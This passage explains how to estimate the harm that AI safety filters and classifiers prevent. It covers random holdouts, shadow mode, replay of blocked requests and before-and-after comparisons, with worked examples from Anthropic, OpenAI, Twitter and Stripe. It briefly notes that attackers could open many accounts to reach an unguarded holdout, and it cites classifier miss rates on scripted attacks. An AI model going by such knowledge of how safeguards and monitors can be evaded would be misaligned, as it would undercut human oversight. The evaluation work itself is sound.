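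Suppose nurses switch the filter on for patients who sound confused on the phone, and nobody records why. Within the high-risk group, the guarded patients might then have had a risk of 800 per 100,000 without the filter, while the unguarded patients have a risk of 400. If the filter removes 65 percent of the harm, the guarded patients' risk falls to 280, which looks like a reduction of only 30 percent when compared with 400. More data of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate but would not correct the error.

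Adjustment also fails if there are no comparable unguarded conversations. If the operator had guarded every high-risk conversation, the logs would contain no information about how dangerous such conversations are without the filter. A statistical model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from low-risk conversations.

Analysts can safely adjust only for characteristics from before the filter acted, such as the user's age or first question. Adjusting for later behavior can remove part of the filter's effect. This would happen if an analyst compared only users who asked the same number of questions, because people often ask again when the filter blocks them.

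### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's newest models seem to offer a natural experiment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

Comparing Fable and Mythos users would reveal little about Fable's safeguards, whether the comparison measures misuse or dangerous outputs, because the results would mostly reflect who the users are. Anthropic vets Mythos users, which is a likely reason if they rarely misuse the model, and a low rate of misuse among them could make Fable's safeguards look harmful. Counting dangerous outputs could instead make the safeguards look extremely effective, because Mythos users would probably produce far more working exploits (programs that take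 advantage of a software flaw) as part of their work testing security.

Sending the same prompts to both models would remove this problem. Anthropic has published one such comparison for useful work. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap of 0.7 percentage points to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Running dangerous prompts through both models would show what the safeguards prevent.

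Even then, Mythos would still have some safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards" for biology and cybersecurity. If this is still true of version 5.2, the comparison would measure how much more harm Fable's safeguards prevent than Mythos's do.

The evaluator would also have to decide what counts as Fable's answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that most requests Fable's classifiers block can go to a less capable Opus model instead, and that this happens automatically by default in Claude's apps. Suppose Mythos answers 80 of 100 test prompts dangerously. Fable's classifiers block 75 of these 80, and Opus gives a dangerous answer to 10 of the 75. The preventable fraction would be 1 − 5/80, or 94 percent, if the evaluator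 counted only Fable's own answers, but 1 − 15/80, or 81 percent, if they counted every answer users receive. An evaluator who used the developer interface would get 94 percent, because automatic switching is off there unless a developer sets it up.

Opus may also give less useful instructions than Fable would have, which is why Anthropic chose it as the replacement. A grader should therefore record how much each answer would help an attacker, not just whether it is dangerous.

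### Withholding the filter from a random share of users

In a random holdout, the operator withholds a safety layer from a randomly chosen part of live traffic. Randomization avoids systematic differences between the two groups in unknown variables as well as known ones (FDA, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, 2001, the American edition of ICH's guide). The confused patients would be about equally common in both groups, even though nobody recorded their confusion.

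A holdout doesn't need to be large. The table shows what the health assistant's operator could expect in one month with two million conversations.

| Share without the filter | Harms in the holdout | Additional harms due to the holdout | 95 percent interval for the preventable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 | 13 | 45 to 78 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 | 65 | 57 to 72 percent |
| 50 percent | 1,000 | 650 | 60 to 69 percent |

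Increasing the holdout from 5 to 50 percent would cause ten times as many additional harms and make the estimate only slightly more precise. The operator could get a similar improvement by continuing the 5 percent holdout for a few months, though this would also add harms each month.

The harm must be mild enough to justify withholding protection, and the operator must be able to detect injuries equally well in both arms. As in a trial, each user should stay in one arm.

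Attackers may still try to get into the holdout. With a 1 percent holdout, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63 percent chance that at least one is unguarded. If the layer protects against people patient enough to do this, the operator can limit the holdout to long-standing accounts, but the result will then apply only to the owners of such accounts.

### Twitter's test of a second thought

Twitter ran a large experiment of this kind in early 2021, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022). It tested a message that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. Users could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter randomly assigned each user to one of two groups the first time they tried to send a reply that its algorithm rated as offensive. One group saw the message whenever they wrote an eligible reply, up to twice a day. The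 algorithm rated the control group's replies in the same way, but those users never saw the message. The trial included 219,052 users and lasted six weeks.

Users who saw the message canceled 9 percent of the replies that triggered it and revised another 22 percent. Users in this group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a reduction of 6.4 percent (95 percent interval about 4 to 9 percent). Without a control group, Twitter could have reported that the message stopped or changed 31 percent of offensive replies.

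The gap probably exists mainly because most offensive replies did not trigger the message. Users in the trial wrote only about two eligible replies each, partly because of the daily limit. Some replies may also have still been offensive after revision.

Comparison with the control group also showed a benefit that counting canceled replies would have missed. After the reply that brought them into the trial, control users wrote another 116,544 eligible replies, while users who saw the message wrote another 103,347. By these figures, the message reduced later attempts by about 11 percent, apart from any attempts it then stopped.

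One weakness of the 6.4 percent reduction is that the same algorithm chose which replies to question and later counted the offensive ones. A user who learned to word insults so that the algorithm missed them would appear to have improved. Before the trial, human reviewers agreed with the algorithm on 95 percent of the replies it had selected, but that check didn't cover offensive replies it had missed.

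Twitter's method of enrolling users only when the message would appear could save the health assistant's operator a lot of work, because the filter blocks only 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations. According to the invented figures for the assistant, the filter stops 770 dangerous answers, one in ten of which would injure someone. Those answers would cause 77 injuries without the filter, compared with 12 injuries with it, among people who are turned away and then guess the dose or ask elsewhere.

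The operator could therefore wait until the filter is about to block a user for the first time, and only then decide at random whether to let it. The trial would compare risks of 7.7 and 1.2 percent, so researchers would have to follow up only about 150 people per arm, or 300 in total, instead of 50,000. This design would miss any effect the filter has on conversations it doesn't block, such as slowing down every answer or making users too trusting.

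### Rolling out the filter in random order

A company that plans to give all its users a new filter can still choose at random who gets it first. Clinical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose the health assistant serves four groups of clinics with equal traffic, and the operator adds the filter to one more group each month. The risk rises during these months because more people have the flu and look up doses. The table gives invented figures for the risk per 100,000 conversations.

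| | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 28 (filter) | 35 (filter) | 42 (filter) |
| Group B | 80 | 35 (filter) | 42 (filter) |
| Group C | 80 | 100 | 42 (filter) |
| Group D | 80 | 100 | 120 |

In every month, the risk is 65 percent lower in the groups with the filter than in those without it. Comparing groups within the same month keeps the flu season from distorting the result. Pooling all the conversations would give average risks of 37 with the filter and 93 without it, a reduction of only 60 percent, because half of the conversations with the filter took place in December, when the risk was highest.

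The order has to be random, because starting with the clinics that report the most overdoses would bring back confounding by indication. The operator should also keep the filter unchanged during the rollout, or the later months would test a different product. Each group needs enough clinics that a single unusual one can't determine the result.

Once group D has the filter, no clinics are left without it, so the operator can't use this design to find out whether the filter still works a year later unless it keeps a small holdout.

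### Shadow mode

A filter in shadow mode only logs what it would block. The log is useful by itself, but an operator can't measure the filter's full effect without a second arm in which it blocks content.

Anthropic ran its newer classifiers in shadow mode for a month, and they would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first check, which uses little computing power, passed only about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier that uses more. To estimate prevented harm, Anthropic would also have had to check how many of the requests the classifiers would have refused received dangerous answers.

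In shadow mode, users receive the answers that the filter would have blocked, so the health assistant's operator could follow up with them to find out who was injured. In 1,000 such conversations, the operator would find 77 injuries and might conclude that the filter would prevent 77. The real number is 65, because blocking these conversations would lead to 12 injuries among the people turned away. Shadow mode can't show those injuries because it doesn't turn anyone away.

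Shadow mode is most suitable for a new layer, because switching a proven filter to shadow mode would stop it from acting on any traffic, the equivalent of a 100 percent holdout.

### The missing outcomes of blocked requests

Once a filter is active, its decisions hide information needed to evaluate it. If it blocks a question about insulin, nobody finds out whether the assistant would have given a dangerous answer or whether the user would have followed it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a system with data collected while using the system one wants to improve.

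The standard example comes from American courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a defendant is released before trial and commits another crime or fails to appear in court, the records will show it. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Developers of software that predicts these outcomes therefore lack outcome data on many of the people judges considered most dangerous.

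*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to use only the cases that went ahead, though this is the easiest solution. The health assistant gives 30 dangerous answers in the 99,000 conversations that its filter allows. The operator doesn't know how many of the 1,000 blocked conversations would have led to a dangerous answer. It could be none or all of them, so the filter might have stopped anywhere from 0 to 97 percent of dangerous answers.

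*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that allow an exact estimate. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of going ahead. A judge may notice things in court that aren't in the data, which violates the first assumption and often leaves researchers with only a range of possible estimates.

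The operator can store the text a filter uses to make its decisions, so hidden information is less of a problem. But most filters block everything above a fixed score, which leaves no comparable unblocked cases. This may be why the usual corrections for biased samples help so little. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these corrections often fail under selective labels even when all relevant factors are recorded.

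### Stripe's release of blocked payments

The payment company Stripe collects the missing data by letting some suspicious payments through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the company ran into the problem. Stripe had trained a model to recognize fraud and used it to block payments with a risk score above 50. A year later, a new model trained the same way on more recent data performed much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model, which had blocked so many fraudulent payments that the new data no longer showed what fraud looked like.

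The simplest remedy is to release a random 5 percent of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates this with made-up numbers. Of one million payments, 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked, but the company releases 5,000 of them. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so if 4,000 of the released payments turn out to be fraudulent, about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50. The model therefore flags about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89 percent.

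Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment then counts as one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 1 in 5 chance counts as five. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased but can make it erratic, because a single fraudulent payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of release counts as a thousand.

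The company has to log each payment's score and chance of release, and what it did with the payment. It also has to wait for the outcome, because cardholders may take weeks or months to notice and dispute a charge. Manapat therefore waits about 60 days before using the data. Injuries from bad medical advice can also take time to appear in the records, so an operator who counts too early will miss some.

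Random release can also show what would happen at a different threshold. If Stripe wants to block only payments scoring above 62 instead of 50, it already has a sample of those between 50 and 62. The health assistant's operator has no such sample and can't tell from its logs whether a more lenient filter would be almost as safe.

This method suits fraud unusually well because fraud losses can be measured in money. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud the company lets through on purpose, but no company could set a similar budget for overdoses or nerve agents.

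### Replaying blocked requests

When letting blocked requests through would be too dangerous, the operator can replay a random sample of them offline. It sends them to the unguarded assistant in a secure environment and has experts grade the answers, which nobody outside the test sees.

Many of the blocked requests may be harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that, in the company's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the replacement model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could be misused. If so, most of the requests the old version blocked were harmless.

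Suppose the health assistant's operator sends 200 of the 1,000 blocked requests to the unguarded assistant, and pharmacists judge 60 of the answers dangerous. This suggests that all 1,000 requests would have led to about 300 dangerous answers (95 percent interval about 240 to 360). If one in ten dangerous answers injures someone, the filter prevented about 30 injuries through these blocks, fewer than the 77 in the example.

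The replay's estimate is too low because the operator sent only the message that the filter had blocked. A message such as "How much more can I give her?" is harmless without the name of the medicine. In the real conversation, the user had given the medicine's name and the child's weight several messages earlier. When the operator replays the same 200 requests with the whole conversation, 154 lead to dangerous answers. That implies 770 dangerous answers and 77 injuries. Subtracting the 12 injuries among people whose requests the filter blocks leaves 65 prevented harms, as in the trial.

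The same precaution matters for Fable, whose classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. To replay an AI agent's request, the operator also has to reproduce the websites and programs the agent was using, because the agent may act differently if they have changed since the original request.

The replay provides only the number of dangerous answers. The operator needs other evidence to estimate how many of those answers would have injured someone and how many people the block harmed. If only one dangerous answer in twenty led to an injury, the estimate from the same 154 answers would be about 27 prevented harms instead of 65.

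To calculate the share of dangerous answers that the filter stops, the operator must also look for dangerous answers in the conversations it allowed. A random sample of 10,000 allowed conversations would contain only about three. A more efficient method is to check a larger share of the conversations that scored close to the filter's threshold and weight the results as Stripe does. The operator still needs a small random sample of the rest, because the filter may give very low scores to attacks it fails to recognize.

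A replay also requires stored conversations, and some customers don't allow storage. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, but some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements rule out storage can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. A replay of stored Mythos requests would leave these customers out. They may send unusually many requests that look like attacks, so the results might not apply to them.

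## Judging before-and-after comparisons

Companies usually change a safeguard for all users at once. This leaves no unguarded group for comparison, so they compare results from before and after the change. The difference measures the safeguard's effect only if nothing else that influences the results changed in between, including how the company measures them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an unusually detailed before-and-after comparison. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users in mental distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. OpenAI announced that the update had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fall short of its standards.

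The update is part of the model itself, so the previous version, from August 15, has to stand in for the unguarded system.

### Three results for one update

OpenAI measured the change in three areas and in three ways. The table shows by how much unsatisfactory responses fell.

| | Clinicians' ratings | Live traffic | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39 percent | 65 percent | 89 percent |
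| Emotional reliance on AI | 42 percent | about 80 percent | 94 percent |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52 percent | 65 percent | 61 percent |

OpenAI published the automated results as compliance rates. For psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, and 1 − 8/73 is 89 percent. (Compliance rose by 65 percentage points, which only happens to match the 65 percent from live traffic.)

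The results for psychosis and mania range from 39 to 89 percent partly because they use different baselines. For live traffic and the automated test, OpenAI compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. If the August version handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o, the new model would show a larger improvement over the August version than over GPT-4o.

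The three measurements also use different cases. The live-traffic figure covers difficult conversations that users had. The clinicians judged 677 responses to difficult conversations about mental health. For the automated test, OpenAI picked more than 1,000 conversations because they were likely to draw a bad response.

The clinicians also applied a different standard. They used their professional judgment, and agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of responses. The other two results count responses that do not "fully comply" with OpenAI's taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad behavior, so a response can fail because of a small omission. OpenAI also used the taxonomies to train the model, so these results partly measure how well the model learned the grading criteria. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, although the clinicians came from the same network of experts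 that helped with the update.

The three results are much closer together for self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing and working on for some time. They are furthest apart in the two areas OpenAI had just built new tests for.

### Tests built from old failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because a test that every model passes doesn't show what to improve. But tests chosen this way can exaggerate progress in two ways.

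One is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts (all numbers in this example are invented). The model fails 90 percent of the time on 1,000 hard prompts and 10 percent of the time on 9,000 easier ones. In the first round it fails on 900 hard and 900 easier prompts, and the evaluator makes these 1,800 prompts into a test. The evaluator then runs the same model again:

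Hard prompts: 0.90 × 900 = 810 failures

Easier prompts: 0.10 × 900 = 90 failures

The model now fails on 900 of the 1,800 prompts. Its failure rate has fallen from 100 to 50 percent, although nobody has changed the model. Most of the easier prompts were in the test only because the model failed on them by chance the first time.

The evaluator can avoid this error by rerunning the old model on the finished test and using the new result as the baseline. OpenAI ran its new tests on the August model after building them. That model still failed 73 percent of the mental health test, so regression to the mean probably explains little of the reported gain.

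A test built from the old model's failures favors the new model, even if the evaluator reruns the old one. Suppose two models each fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and neither model's failures change from run to run. The models are equally bad, but their failures are unrelated, so only 100 prompts make both fail. On a test built from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model will fail on all of them and the new model on 100, so the new model will look 90 percent better. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old one look 90 percent better.

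This is an extreme case, because successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses. If the new model were equally bad overall and shared half of the old one's failures, the test would show a 50 percent improvement.

The same problem can recur with every release. OpenAI's October model passes 97.6 percent of the emotional reliance test, so the company will need harder cases to find the remaining faults, and the obvious source is the prompts that model failed. If each new model failed on a different tenth of prompts, and each test came from the previous model's failures, a company could announce a 90 percent improvement every year while users received as many bad answers as before.

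OpenAI's older tests provide a partial check. The company also built these around failures, but presumably those of earlier models, so they should favor the October model over the August one less than the newer tests do.

| Test | Failures, August model | Failures, October model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7 percent | 7.4 percent | 90 percent |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3 percent | 2.4 percent | 95 percent |
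| Self-harm, intent (older) | 12.6 percent | 6.7 percent | 47 percent |
| Self-harm, instructions (older) | 19.5 percent | 11.0 percent | 44 percent |

On nine other older tests, covering subjects such as hate speech, extremism and illegal activities, failures fell by a median of 26 percent. The results ranged from a 12 percent increase to a 58 percent decrease.

The choice of cases does not explain all of the large gains on the new tests, because the update also specifically targeted mental health and emotional reliance. It targeted self-harm too, but the two self-harm tests are older. Gains on those tests were about half as large as on the new tests and larger than for most other subjects, as one would expect if both the training and the choice of cases mattered. However, the self-harm gains may also have been smaller because OpenAI had already worked on that subject and had fewer easy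 improvements left.

A fairer test would use conversations chosen without looking at any model's answers. If that yields too few failures, the evaluator can use every prompt that either model fails on. In the invented example, this combined test has 1,900 prompts, and each model fails on 1,000 of them, which correctly shows a tie. If the new model instead failed on only 500 of the original 10,000 prompts, the combined test would show 1,000 failures for the old model and 500 for the new one, which is the true ratio. Leaving out the prompts that neither model fails on doesn't change either count.

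### What else changed between August and October

The live-traffic results are more useful for estimating the update's effect on users because they do not depend on a collection of old failures. But OpenAI writes that it observed the improvements in production "as we launched the new model", which suggests that it compared traffic from before and after the launch. In that case, anything else that changed in those weeks could have affected the results. Having both models answer the same recent conversations would remove most of this uncertainty.

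The users may have changed between the two periods. In the previous section's example, a fifth of the health assistant's unguarded conversations are high-risk, with 400 harmful outcomes per 100,000, and the rest are low-risk, with 25 per 100,000, so the average is 100. If an advertising campaign brings in many new users with simple questions, and the high-risk share drops to a tenth, the average falls to 62.5 (0.10 × 400 + 0.90 × 25), a drop of more than a third without any filter. ChatGPT's users and their reasons for using it may have changed between August and October, because the school year starts then in many countries.

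A reported failure rate can also change because the company changed how it finds the conversations it measures. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it notes that a detector that finds a useful share of such rare cases will also flag some harmless messages. Suppose a detector searches one million messages and finds 90 of the 100 real cases, along with 100 harmless messages. The model responds badly to 27 of those 90 cases and to none of the harmless messages, so its failure rate is 27/190, or 14 percent. If engineers then loosen the detector so that it flags 300 harmless messages and the same 90 real cases, the failure rate falls to 27/390, or 7 percent, even though users are getting the same responses as before.

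OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and methods will keep changing and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Changing the grader causes the same problem, because even a small change in its false alarm rate can distort a low measured failure rate.

Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65 percent reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. Rerouting could also have changed which conversations the default model handled. If it sent the default model more difficult conversations, the live-traffic figure would understate the model's improvement, and if it sent them elsewhere, the figure would overstate it. Testing the old and new models with rerouting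 on and off would separate the effect of the new model from that of rerouting, like the four combinations of the health assistant's input and output filters.

The timing of a launch can also mislead, because companies often add safeguards after something has gone wrong. This allows regression to the mean to affect comparisons of clinics, as it does with prompts. Suppose twenty groups of clinics use the health assistant, and each has a long-run average of 100 harmful outcomes a month. By chance, the worst group will typically have about 119 in a given month. If the operator gives that group a useless filter, its expected number next month is still 100, so the filter will seem to have prevented 16 percent of the harm.

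### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the choice of "before"

Another comparison from October 2025 suggested that ChatGPT's safety had got worse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 52 of them and GPT-5 to 63, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

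OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the developer interface instead of ChatGPT and had run the test before the October update. Given that timing, the two organizations' results do not conflict, because GPT-5 may have been worse than GPT-4o at its August launch and better after the October update.

CCDH's result also helps explain why OpenAI's figures differ. Clinicians found that the October model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers on self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gives 52 harmful answers, as it did in CCDH's test, the October model would give about 25. That is 60 percent fewer than the 63 from the earlier GPT-5, close to the reductions of 61 percent on OpenAI's automated test and 65 percent in live traffic. The October model can therefore show a 52 or a 60 percent improvement, depending on which older model it is compared with.

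The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation combines different prompts and graders. CCDH's sample is also small. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives the ratio of 63 to 52 a 95 percent interval of about 0.93 to 1.58, which would put the reduction between 48 and 70 percent.

The same interval shows that GPT-5's 11 additional harmful answers could be due to chance. Since both models received the same prompts, McNemar's test could show whether the difference is statistically significant. It would be significant only if the models' results differed on 31 or fewer prompts.

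CCDH blamed GPT-5's more harmful responses on a change in how OpenAI trains its models, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). GPT-4o was trained to refuse dangerous requests, while GPT-5 was trained in "safe-completion", which means giving as much help as it safely can. This change could explain the result, but the two models were released more than a year apart and differ in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require comparing two versions of GPT-5, one trained to refuse and one trained in safe-completion. Graders would also need a clear rule for partial answers, since a strict grader might count many of them as harmful and a lenient one very few.

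### Historical controls in medicine

Medical researchers have studied how wrong comparisons with the past can be. *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice* (Gelband, 1983) describes a 1982 study in which Sacks, Chalmers and Smith examined six therapies. Each had been tested in at least two randomized trials and at least two trials with historical controls, meaning patients treated earlier.

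All six therapies looked more beneficial in the trials with historical controls than in the randomized trials. Patients who received the new therapy fared about equally well in both types of trial, but the historical control patients did considerably worse than the randomized ones. The error was therefore mainly in the "before" figure. Sacks and his colleagues adjusted some of the results for known differences in the patients' prognosis, but the results changed little.

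Gelband also recounts the history of chemotherapy for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In the 1970s, nearly half of the patients who received chemotherapy before their cancer had visibly spread lived for two years without a recurrence, compared with 20 percent of patients in the 1960s. But in the meantime, hospitals had acquired CT scanners, which were much better at showing whose cancer had already spread, and surgeons had begun to remove tumors that had spread to the lungs. The Mayo Clinic used both advances without the chemotherapy, and its patients survived just as well. The scanner is like a change in the detector that selects conversations, and the surgery is like a second safeguard launched at the same time.

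A randomized trial published in 1986 nevertheless found that chemotherapy prevented many recurrences. The historical comparison had also suggested that chemotherapy helped, but it could not have convinced anyone who knew about the scanners and the surgery.

The bias can be large compared with the benefit of a typical new treatment. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined 48 randomized comparisons in childhood cancer. Researchers planning such a trial predict how well the control group will do, usually from earlier patients, so the study used these predictions in place of historical controls. The median benefit of the new treatments was 2.0 percentage points compared with the actual control groups and 6.5 points compared with the predictions.

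Subtracting a standard correction would not solve the problem, because the error varies too much between groups. The control groups did 3.8 points better than predicted on average, but individual groups ranged from 23 points worse to 34 points better. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical evidence, describes a similar spread in 19 comparisons of lung cancer patients who received the same treatment at different times. Death rates among the later patients ranged from 24 percent lower to 46 percent higher than among the earlier ones.

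Other reviews are less discouraging about nonrandomized studies. *Using Multiple Types of Studies in Systematic Reviews of Health Care Interventions* examined 49 studies that compared the results of randomized and nonrandomized trials. The results did not differ considerably in 53 percent of these studies, differed considerably in 35 percent, and were mixed in the rest. That review covers nonrandomized trials in general, many of which have better controls than old records. Colditz, Miller and Mosteller (1989), in *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy. I*, found that new therapies showed about the same average gain in all types of study except nonrandomized trials with sequential assignment to therapy, which favored the new therapy significantly more.

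The FDA edition of ICH's guide to control groups classifies comparisons with a patient's own earlier condition as external controls. Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without the treatment, though they sometimes think of the patient as "his own control". ICH requires a dramatic effect with any external control. In a before-and-after comparison, the effect should also follow treatment quickly and be unlikely to have occurred by itself, as with general anesthesia. In less obvious cases, ICH expects a much larger difference and stronger statistical significance than in a trial with a concurrent control group.

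Some safety layers meet ICH's conditions. If an operator turns on a filter at noon and answers containing a certain recipe fall from 200 an hour to 2, the operator doesn't need a control group to see that the filter blocks the recipe. A gradual reduction in bad responses over seven weeks is much harder to interpret when the company is also changing its detectors and other safeguards.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict for AI than for medicine. Medical care generally improves, so comparing a new treatment's patients with earlier ones tends to make the treatment look better than it is. Newer AI models may likewise behave better for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. But attackers also learn, and more capable models can do more damage when they fail, so harm might have risen without the safeguard, in which case a before-and-after comparison would understate its benefit.

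### Accounting for the trend

An operator that can't run a randomized trial can use an interrupted time series, which is better than comparing a single measurement from before the launch with a single one from after. The analyst measures the risk many times before and after the safeguard launches, works out the trend from the earlier measurements, and extends it to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard.

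Suppose regular updates to the underlying model have been making the health assistant safer. Its unguarded risk falls by 5 per 100,000 each month, from 125 in January to 100 in June, and the filter launches in July.

| Average risk per 100,000 | |
|---|---|
| January to June, no filter | 112.5 |
| July to December, expected from the trend without a filter | 82.5 |
| July to December, measured with the filter | 28.9 |

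Comparing the two half-years directly gives a reduction of 1 − 28.9/112.5, or 74 percent. Comparing against the trend gives 1 − 28.9/82.5, or 65 percent, which is the filter's true effect in this example.

Analysts usually fit all the months at once with an equation such as this one:

Risk = a + b × t + c × F + d × F × s

Here t is the number of months since January, s is the number of months since the launch, and F is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump at the launch, and d is any later change in the trend. In the example, a is 125, b is −5, c is −61.75 and d is 3.25. d is positive because the filter removes a constant 65 percent of a shrinking risk and so prevents fewer harms each month, not because the filter is becoming less effective.

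The estimate of c is often the most convincing part of a before-and-after comparison. New users and better models tend to change the risk gradually, while a filter should change the risk as soon as it starts working. If the risk began to fall two months before the launch, or fell smoothly throughout, the filter is probably not the main cause.

This method needs enough earlier measurements to show a trend, but OpenAI published only the size of the reduction. It also assumes that the trend would have continued. A risk that falls by 5 every month would reach zero in less than two years, and a straight line extended past that point would predict a negative risk. Measurements from neighboring months also tend to be similar, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow unless the analyst corrects for it. The method can't separate the filter's effect from the effect of anything else that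 changed on the same day.

### Adding a comparison series

A similar product that did not get the safeguard can show what would have happened anyway. Suppose the risk on one product falls from 100 to 50 per 100,000 after the company adds a new filter. Over the same period, the risk on an unchanged product with similar users falls from 100 to 77. Without the filter, the first product's risk would probably have fallen to about 77 as well, so the filter's effect is:

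1 − 50/77 = 35 percent

An analyst using the simple comparison would have credited the filter with 50 percent. The 35 percent is correct only if both products would have changed in the same way without the filter. The analyst can check whether they did so in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

If the products start at different levels of risk, the analyst also has to decide whether to expect both risks to fall by the same percentage or by the same amount. Suppose the unchanged product's risk falls from 200 to 154, again a drop of 23 percent. If the percentage is the same, the expected risk for the first product is still 77, and the filter prevents 35 percent of the harm. If the amount is the same, the expected risk is 100 − 46, or 54, and the filter prevents only 7 percent. The analyst may be able to tell from earlier months which assumption fits better,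 and a cautious company would publish both results.

Spillover can distort this comparison too. If blocked users switch to the unguarded product, the filter looks more effective than it is, because harm falls in the filtered product and rises in the unguarded one.

OpenAI's older tests can serve as a rough comparison for its October update. Failures fell by a median of 26 percent on the nine tests covering subjects the update did not target. If the same general improvement would have lowered self-harm failures by 26 percent, the work aimed at self-harm accounts for a further reduction of 24 to 28 percent on the two older self-harm tests, instead of the full 44 to 47 percent. This is only an illustration, since results on the nine tests varied too widely to show a clear common trend. A measure of how much safer the whole October model is should also include the general improvement.

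### Keeping the measurement the same

A company can correct for changed graders more easily than for changed users, provided it has kept the old conversations. It can mix responses from before and after the launch, hide their dates, and have the same graders rescore them all. ICH recommends the same for external controls. The company should also rerun its current detector on the old traffic, because regrading can't correct for conversations that the old detector never found.

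ICH also advises choosing the external control before comparing any results. If no single control is clearly best, researchers can use several and require the new treatment to beat the one with the best results. Under this rule, OpenAI would compare the October model with both GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 on the same conversations and report the smaller improvement. If CCDH's result is right, GPT-4o was the better of the two on self-harm, so the clinicians' 52 percent would be a more cautious headline figure than the 65 percent from live traffic.

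A company can also check how much its measurements vary when its safeguards stay the same. It picks dates on which it changed no safeguard, treats each as a launch date, and calculates the before-and-after difference. If the health assistant's risk moved by 30 percent or more around many of these dates, a fall of 35 percent after a real launch would be weak evidence that the filter worked. If the risk rarely moved by more than 5 percent, the same fall would be hard to explain as ordinary variation, though another change on the launch date could still have caused it.

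## From test results to harm prevented in the world

Anthropic's classifiers let through 4.4 percent of scripted attacks in testing. How much harm they prevent in the world also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how long those people persist, how far they would get without it, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in a mathematical model for deliberate misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so the model contains no measurements from a real product.

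The calculation gives the harm that a guarded assistant adds compared with no assistant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of difference "harmful capability uplift" and argues that it should be a core measure of AI safety. The same calculation also gives the harm that the safeguards prevent, which is a different quantity.

### Treating safeguards as a delay

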